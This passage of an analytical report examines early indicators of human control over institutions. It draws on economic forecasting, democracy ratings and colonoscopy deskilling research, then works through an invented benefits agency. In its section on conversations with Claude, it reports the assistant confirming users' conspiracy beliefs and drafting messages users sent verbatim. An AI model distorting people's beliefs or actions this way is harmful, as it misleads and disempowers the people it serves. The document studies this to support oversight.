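The index's most prominent recent failure was a false recession signal. The Conference Board's rule for signaling a recession requires the index to fall at an annual rate of more than about 4% over six months, with no more than about half of its components rising. The index met these conditions in 2022 and kept falling almost every month until early 2024.

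In July 2022, the Conference Board said that a recession around the end of the year was likely. During 2023 it repeatedly moved the expected start later, and in February 2024 it said that the index no longer signalled a recession. The NBER has not identified a recession in those years, and the US economy grew by more than 2% in 2023.

A common explanation is that the index gives manufacturing and financial conditions a lot of weight, while spending on services kept the economy growing. The components correctly showed that factories were struggling and interest rates had risen sharply, but their connection with the economy as a whole had weakened. The connection between compute thresholds and what they are meant to indicate can weaken in the same way.

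The index can still be useful after one false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A company lost little if it studied its finances more closely in 2022, but it may have lost a great deal if it cancelled a new factory.

### Why ratings of democracy can fall late

Political scientists have a harder measurement problem, because they disagree about how to recognise the event itself. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate aspects of each country's politics, such as media freedom and the independence of its courts. It aims for at least five experts per question. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for experts who are stricter or less consistent than others, and produces indices between 0 and 1.

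Part of the delay comes from the publication schedule. V-Dem normally publishes its ratings in March for the previous year, so a law that weakened the courts in January 2025 would first affect a published score about 14 months later.

The questions themselves can add to the delay. Experts mostly choose between a few broad categories to describe how a country works in practice. Elected leaders often weaken democracy through small, formally legal steps, and no single step may justify moving a country into a lower category. The government may already control the courts by the time experts agree that they are no longer independent.

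Researchers then must decide when a fall is large enough to matter. The Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which uses V-Dem's scores, requires a country's electoral democracy index to fall by at least 0.1 in total. A country that loses 0.02 a year would take five years to qualify. The dataset would then date the decline from its first year, which makes the warning look earlier than it was.

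V-Dem's scores gave attentive readers some warning of Hungary's democratic decline, but its classification of the country gave almost none. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and adopted a new constitution the next year. Hungary's scores fell during the following decade, and in 2020 V-Dem first reported that the country was no longer a democracy.

### Forecasting the fall of a government

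Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to forecast political crises directly in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They studied civil wars and adverse regime changes, including abrupt moves away from democracy, between 1955 and 2003. Their main model used only four factors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination. Two years ahead, it distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would not, with over 80% accuracy.

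That figure is easy to misread because crises are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 cases are followed by a crisis, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those cases and 80% of the rest. It flags 16 of the 20, but also 196 of the other 980, so only about one warning in 13 is correct. This is good enough to decide which countries to study more closely, much as a compute threshold selects models for testing, but too weak to justify sanctions against any particular government.

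The model is also better at identifying which countries are vulnerable than at identifying when they are in danger. Infant mortality and regime type usually change slowly, so a country can remain at high risk for decades. A model designed for abrupt changes may miss an elected leader who weakens democracy gradually.

### Experts or countable facts?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether expert ratings measure democratic decline correctly in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected measures that depend less on judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are killed or imprisoned. Expert ratings showed a global decline over the previous decade, but these measures showed little sign of one.

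Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because news coverage of threats to democracy has increased. They acknowledge that leaders may also now undermine democracy in ways the objective measures do not capture. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, replied that these measures cover too little of what democracy involves. They also found little evidence that growing pessimism among experts explained V-Dem's results.

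Both sides' measures have weaknesses as early warnings. Election results are hard to misjudge, but they may come years after a government takes control of the courts or broadcasters. Experts could notice those changes sooner, but might also react to alarming news about changes that turn out to be harmless. When the two kinds of measure disagree, it makes sense to investigate particular countries and institutions, because a global average can't show which measure is right.

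### What makes a leading indicator useful

These three fields suggest that an early indicator should have a known mechanism connecting it to the event, enough past events to test it against, and enough warning time for people to act. It should also leave little opportunity to improve the figure without improving the underlying situation.

| Condition | Industrial safety | Leading Economic Index | Democracy monitoring |
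|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Strong for leaks and failed safeguards; weak for injury rates | Good for most components, but it can change | Plausible, but leaders use different methods |
| Repeated past events | Many minor events but few major accidents | Nine recessions from 1960 to 2020 | Many cases, but researchers disagree about how to measure them |
| Time to act | Often, but the length is unknown | About seven months on average | Little from annual ratings; two years from some forecasts, without a precise date |
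| Resistance to gaming | Fair for failures, poor for safety activities | High | Mixed |

No field fully meets all four. Economics comes closest, and its index still gave a false alarm that lasted more than a year.

The first two conditions often conflict. To find events frequent enough to count, a safety manager has to look further back from the explosion, from major leaks to failed alarms and then to late inspections. Each step back provides more data but makes the link to an explosion less certain. Training compute has the same problem. It is worse for human control over institutions, because there may be no past cases of irreversible loss of control to AI to test an indicator against.

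How well an indicator resists gaming depends partly on what happens to people whose figures are bad. Few people have both a reason to distort the Leading Economic Index and the power to do so, since it combines ten series from across the economy. But a refinery manager whose bonus depends on the number of people trained can raise that number by shortening the course. Hopkins considers measures of activity especially vulnerable because a manager can lower the quality of the work without lying, whereas hiding equipment failures requires some dishonesty. He therefore advises extreme care before linking pay to measures of activity, and says the first response to a bad figure should be to find out why it is bad.

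## Building indicators of human control over institutions

Human control over an institution is harder to measure than a refinery's leaks or a country's output, because it concerns what people could do if they tried. A benefits agency may follow its software's recommendations for years without anyone trying to overrule them on a large scale. Some indicators of lost control change only after such an attempt fails, but others change before the agency hands its first decision to the software.

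### Metrics for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. They do not sort these metrics by timing, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each metric works.

| Metric | Area | When it would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| How well new AI models can persuade people, affect their emotions or create ideologies | Culture | Before people come under that influence, if testers measure it before release |
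| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises | Economy | As companies delegate |
| AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Politics | As governments delegate |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI creates; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Culture | As habits change |
| Complexity of legislation | Politics | Unclear, because laws also grow more complex for other reasons |
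| AI's share of GDP; labour's share of GDP; distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Economy | After companies delegate |
| Whether voting and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Politics | After people lose influence |

The economic statistics are the easiest to collect but among the last to change. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be strong evidence that something had changed. But by then companies would already have replaced many workers. AI's share of GDP would be more specific, but statisticians would first have to separate the return on AI from the return on other capital.

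The metrics that change as people delegate decisions to AI depend on terms that are hard to define. If an AI system reduces 200 possible suppliers to two and a director picks one, it is unclear who made the decision. Kulveit and colleagues list a version of this problem as an open research question: how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

Their argument also suggests an earlier indicator, spending on training, which is not among their metrics. Companies and workers have less reason to invest in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task, so this spending may fall before any automation happens. Training budgets are easy to count, but they also fall in recessions, and they may fall when people expect automation that never arrives.

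### Why these indicators might always be late

People find out whether they control an institution when they try to change what it does. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where citizens still vote and oversight boards still meet, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out. An observer who counted formal powers would find them all in place, and would see that they were weak only when someone used them and nothing changed.

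Delegation also has no obvious equivalent of a planned training run, because an institution can hand over its decisions to AI through thousands of small choices. An official who once spent an hour checking each recommendation may come to spend twenty minutes, and later two, without anyone having decided to stop checking.

Meanwhile, the institution's results may improve. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services. Anyone judging the government by those results would see no reason to investigate, and an official who wanted to keep a slower human process would have to justify the expense.

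Sahoo (2026) gives the most pessimistic version of this argument in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, writing that by the time disempowerment became visible, "it would be structurally irreversible". In his simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with measures such as procedures for contesting decisions.

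Those figures are weak evidence because they follow from the feedback loops Sahoo built into his equations, not from data on real institutions. He argues more convincingly that contesting a decision takes expertise and staff, so a right of appeal may become useless as fast as the people who could make it work disappear.

### Why some could be early

Large institutions usually plan before they automate their main work. A public agency usually needs a budget, a contract and legal authority first, and it often plans to employ fewer people afterwards. Outsiders can read the figures in these documents before the first automated decision, much as a training plan includes an estimate of compute before the model exists.

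Australia's Robodebt scheme, an example from before modern AI, used averaged income data to raise welfare debts automatically, without most of the checks that staff had previously made. The scheme appeared in the 2015–16 federal budget, which gave early notice of the delegation before large-scale use began in 2016. This notice did not prevent the harm, and the government abandoned the method in 2019 and later repaid hundreds of millions of Australian dollars.

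Institutions can also test their capacity before they need it. Hospitals run their backup generators regularly instead of waiting for a power cut. An agency can similarly switch off its AI system for a week, ask staff to decide old cases unaided, or make a small, temporary policy change and time how long it takes. Such planned tests largely answer the argument that control can be observed only when a real attempt fails.

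Small, unplanned steps are a bigger problem for early indicators. Staff may start using chatbots on their own initiative, which no contract would record, and a supplier may add AI features to software that an agency already has. In culture, there is usually no plan to inspect, because millions of people can start asking AI for advice without anyone authorising it. Early indicators are therefore much more realistic for agencies and companies than for a whole society.

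### Leading relative to what?

Both sides can be right because they often have different events in mind. An institution can delegate decisions, lose the capacity to make them itself, cause harm, and finally reach a point where people can't recover control.

| Indicator | Before delegation? | Before loss of capacity? | Before harm? | Before irreversible loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan or signed contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
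| Share of decisions already automated | No | Usually | Sometimes | Probably |
| Failed drill without the system | No | No | Often | Only if people can still rebuild |
| Rise in harmful errors | No | Sometimes | No | Probably |
| Failed attempt to change policy | No | No | Sometimes | Unknown |

An AI system can cause harm before or after an institution loses the staff who used to do the work. A faulty system can cause harm on its first day, while those staff are still there to repair the damage. If the system is accurate, they might retire over several years while it causes little visible harm.

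The pessimists are right that a failed attempt to change policy comes after the loss of capacity that caused it, but that doesn't mean the loss is already permanent. The last column of the table is the least certain because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Kulveit and colleagues call the search for such tipping points a research priority.

For now, an institution can measure how long it could run without its AI system and compare that with how long it would take to rebuild the capacity to do the work itself. If it could run for two weeks but would need three years to rebuild, it can't realistically stop using the system, even if the law allows it to.

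### Records that exist before use begins

Public bodies already have to publish or file some information about their AI systems. The EU's AI Act treats software that judges people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Before a public authority uses such a system, it must register the use in an EU database and assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how the authority will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong, and how people will oversee it.

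These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

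The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponement, also makes the assessment easier to complete. An authority can include or refer to parts of a data protection assessment it has already made, and the AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. Standard questions will make the assessments easier to compare, but they may also encourage standard answers that reveal little about any particular agency.

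A provider may decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register these systems in the database. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that providers must still register them, but with simpler information requirements. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change still weakened transparency. Delegation often starts with preparatory work, such as summarising a claimant's file, so a database without these systems would omit many of the first steps in gradual delegation.

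In the United States, a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress made this requirement law in 2022. The lists include uses that are still in development. In December 2023, Congress's auditors found about 1,200 current and planned uses across 20 agencies, but 15 of the 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Its records are the most relevant of these to human control because the template has fields for how often officials use a tool, what they decide or review themselves, and how people can appeal. But departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

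| Record | When it should appear | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Before a public authority uses a high-risk system | Starts in December 2027; entries on policing, migration and border control are not public |
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Before first use | Covers few private companies; an authority may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases |
| US federal inventories | Yearly, including planned uses | Omit the military and intelligence agencies; uneven quality |
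| UK transparency records | Usually once a tool reaches a pilot or goes into use | Voluntary for local councils; few records at first |

All four can provide warning before delegation spreads, and the American lists can do so while a system is still in development. For EU systems, the call for bids will often be an earlier sign than the registration, because an agency normally buys a system before it prepares to use it.

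These records are early indicators of delegation. Agencies do not have to state in any of them how many employees could still do the work unaided, or how long the agency could run without the system. An authority would need other evidence to find out whether capacity was falling as a result of delegation.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence on lost capacity comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect these growths. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

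The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The rate fell by 6 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres.

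Several other explanations are possible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work, rather than the AI, might be responsible. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

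A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not need laboratory confirmation.

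| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher in the last period than in the first. That range excludes the 31% reduction that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, though it overlaps with their own range of 11% to 47%. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect on them.

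Both results may be correct. When researchers measured unaided work, the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that can manage without AI while its doctors readjust, but less so for one that has to switch it off suddenly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal.

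Whatever caused the fall, the Polish data show why an institution should measure its performance before it adopts AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before adoption. In the months afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. They had therefore done at least as well on their own before adoption as they later did with AI. A hospital that had recorded only the later rates could have mistaken a loss of unaided skill for a benefit of AI.

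Still, both studies measured how well individual doctors perform one task. The Polish centres kept full control over whether to use AI, since they switched it off on some days. We can't tell from the results whether a hospital that depended on AI could change its treatment policy, leave its supplier or overrule the system's priorities.

### What people hand over in conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also studied influence at the level of individuals, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

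Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreement even when the human rating was "moderate".

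Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In the cases the researchers describe, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Signs of actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual distortion of actions in 0.018%. Both of these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

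Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The people who chose to leave ratings may have changed, so this is weak evidence of a trend among all users. Users also approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average, so an institution that relied on satisfaction scores could miss this kind of influence or even reward it.

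The study covers single conversations on a consumer service, so it can't show whether officials defer to AI at work or whether an organisation could reverse a policy. An agency could lose the ability to work without AI even if every employee had accurate beliefs and acted on their own values. Many people could also take bad personal advice from a chatbot while their public institutions remained under human control.

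Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating every lost skill as disempowerment. Their example is people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. An institution should therefore test the skills it would need to challenge or replace its AI system, and can let other skills lapse.

### A benefits agency over four years

The indicators can change at different times, as the example of an invented benefits agency shows. The agency receives 400,000 claims a year, or 1,600 per working day. At the start of the first year, it has 1,000 caseworkers, who each decide 400 claims a year without AI. During that year, it signs a contract for a system that will draft decisions, which an official must approve. The agency counts claims decided this way as automated. The system starts work in the second year.

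| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions it plans to automate next year | 40% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Legal power to override the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who can decide claims unaided | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 200 |
| Override rate: share of the system's drafts that officials change | No system yet | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Working days it could run without the system before payments are late | No limit | 50 | 20 | 12.5 |
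| Policy changes it makes on time | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

**The planned share** changes first, a year before the system handles any claims. But plans can be wrong, and a delayed project would make this figure a false alarm. The agency could also make the figure look better without changing the work. If it counted every claim that an official approves as a human decision, the planned share would fall to zero.

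Such a label might mean little if officials have too little time for each approval. An unaided decision takes an official more than four hours. In the second year, 40 officials approve 160,000 drafts, which leaves about 26 minutes for each draft if they work seven hours a day, 250 days a year. By the fourth year, 10 officials approve 360,000 drafts and have less than 3 minutes for each draft, so the review has become nominal even though a human still approves every claim.

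The legal power to override never changes, so it gives no warning. It is still worth recording because losing it would be serious. But having the power doesn't show whether anyone has the time or knowledge to use it.

**The number of capable staff** starts falling in the second year, as people leave and the agency stops training replacements. Ordinary efficiency measures would make this look like progress, because in the fourth year the agency has 200 capable employees but needs only 100 for the claims it still decides by hand and 10 for approvals. Counting staff by job title would overstate capacity if people had not decided a claim unaided for two years, so the agency needs to test them on real files.

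**The override rate** is the hardest to interpret. If officials change only drafts that are wrong, then

override rate = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that officials catch.

In the second year, 10% of drafts are wrong and officials catch 80% of those, so they override 8% of all drafts. In the fourth year, 5% are wrong and officials catch 20% of those, so the override rate is 1%. The rate would also be 1% if only 1.25% of drafts were wrong and officials still caught 80% of them. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the software has improved or that officials are catching a smaller share of its errors.

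The agency can find out which by adding files with known errors to the officials' work and counting how many they catch. In this example, the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants rises from 3,200 in the second year to 14,400 in the fourth, even though the system's error rate halves.

**The drill** gives the clearest early sign of lost capacity. Payments become late once 16,000 claims are waiting, which is ten days' worth. If s is the number of capable staff, who each decide 1.6 claims a day, the agency can run without the system for

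16,000 ÷ (1,600 − 1.6 × s) days.

With 1,000 capable staff the agency can keep going indefinitely, and with 800 it lasts 50 days. Losing the first fifth of the staff therefore has much more effect than later losses, because even an agency with no capable staff would last ten days. The fourth-year figure of 12.5 days is only slightly better than this worst possible result.

A badly designed drill would hide all this. The agency could pass a one-week test in every year, because payments would not be late yet. The drill should measure how fast the queue grows as well as whether payments arrive on time. It should also be unannounced, because managers could otherwise bring back retired caseworkers or choose a quiet week.

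**Success in changing policy** is the most direct measure of control, and the last to decline. Suppose that a new rule affects 150,000 claims and the supplier needs nine months to update the system. Until then, the agency has to decide all the affected claims by hand, including those the system would normally handle. The next table compares the number of extra caseworkers this would require with the number who are not busy with other claims and approvals.

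| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra caseworkers needed, at a full year's rate of work | 150 | About 263 | About 338 |
| Capable staff who are free | 160 | 180 | 90 |

The agency could have introduced the rule in the second year but not in the third. Nobody noticed that year because ministers asked for only two changes and the existing software could handle both, which gave them a misleadingly perfect success rate. The agency discovered the problem in the fourth year, at least several months after it arose.

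How much this matters depends on how quickly the agency can recover. If each capable caseworker can train one more a year, the agency could return to 1,000 within a year from its level in the second or third year. From its level in the fourth year, it would have 400 capable caseworkers after one year and 800 after two, and would not fully recover until the third. The loss is still reversible, but the supplier can now demand a much higher price when the contract is up for renewal.

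The plan and the drill are therefore the best pair of indicators for this agency. The plan should trigger a duty to record, before the system starts, how well the agency works without it, and to set a minimum result for later drills. If that minimum were 60 days, the second year's result of 50 would bar the agency from automating more claims until it had trained more staff.

Keeping a reserve costs money because, in the fourth year, lasting 50 days without the system would take 800 capable employees, while daily work needs only 110. The agency could reduce the expense by automating less or by having caseworkers decide a random quarter of all claims unaided. Deciding those claims would keep 250 people in practice and provide a regular measure of unaided performance, much as the days without AI did in Poland. But 250 people could keep the agency running for just over 13 days in a full shutdown,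 so it would also need a second supplier or a simpler backup system.
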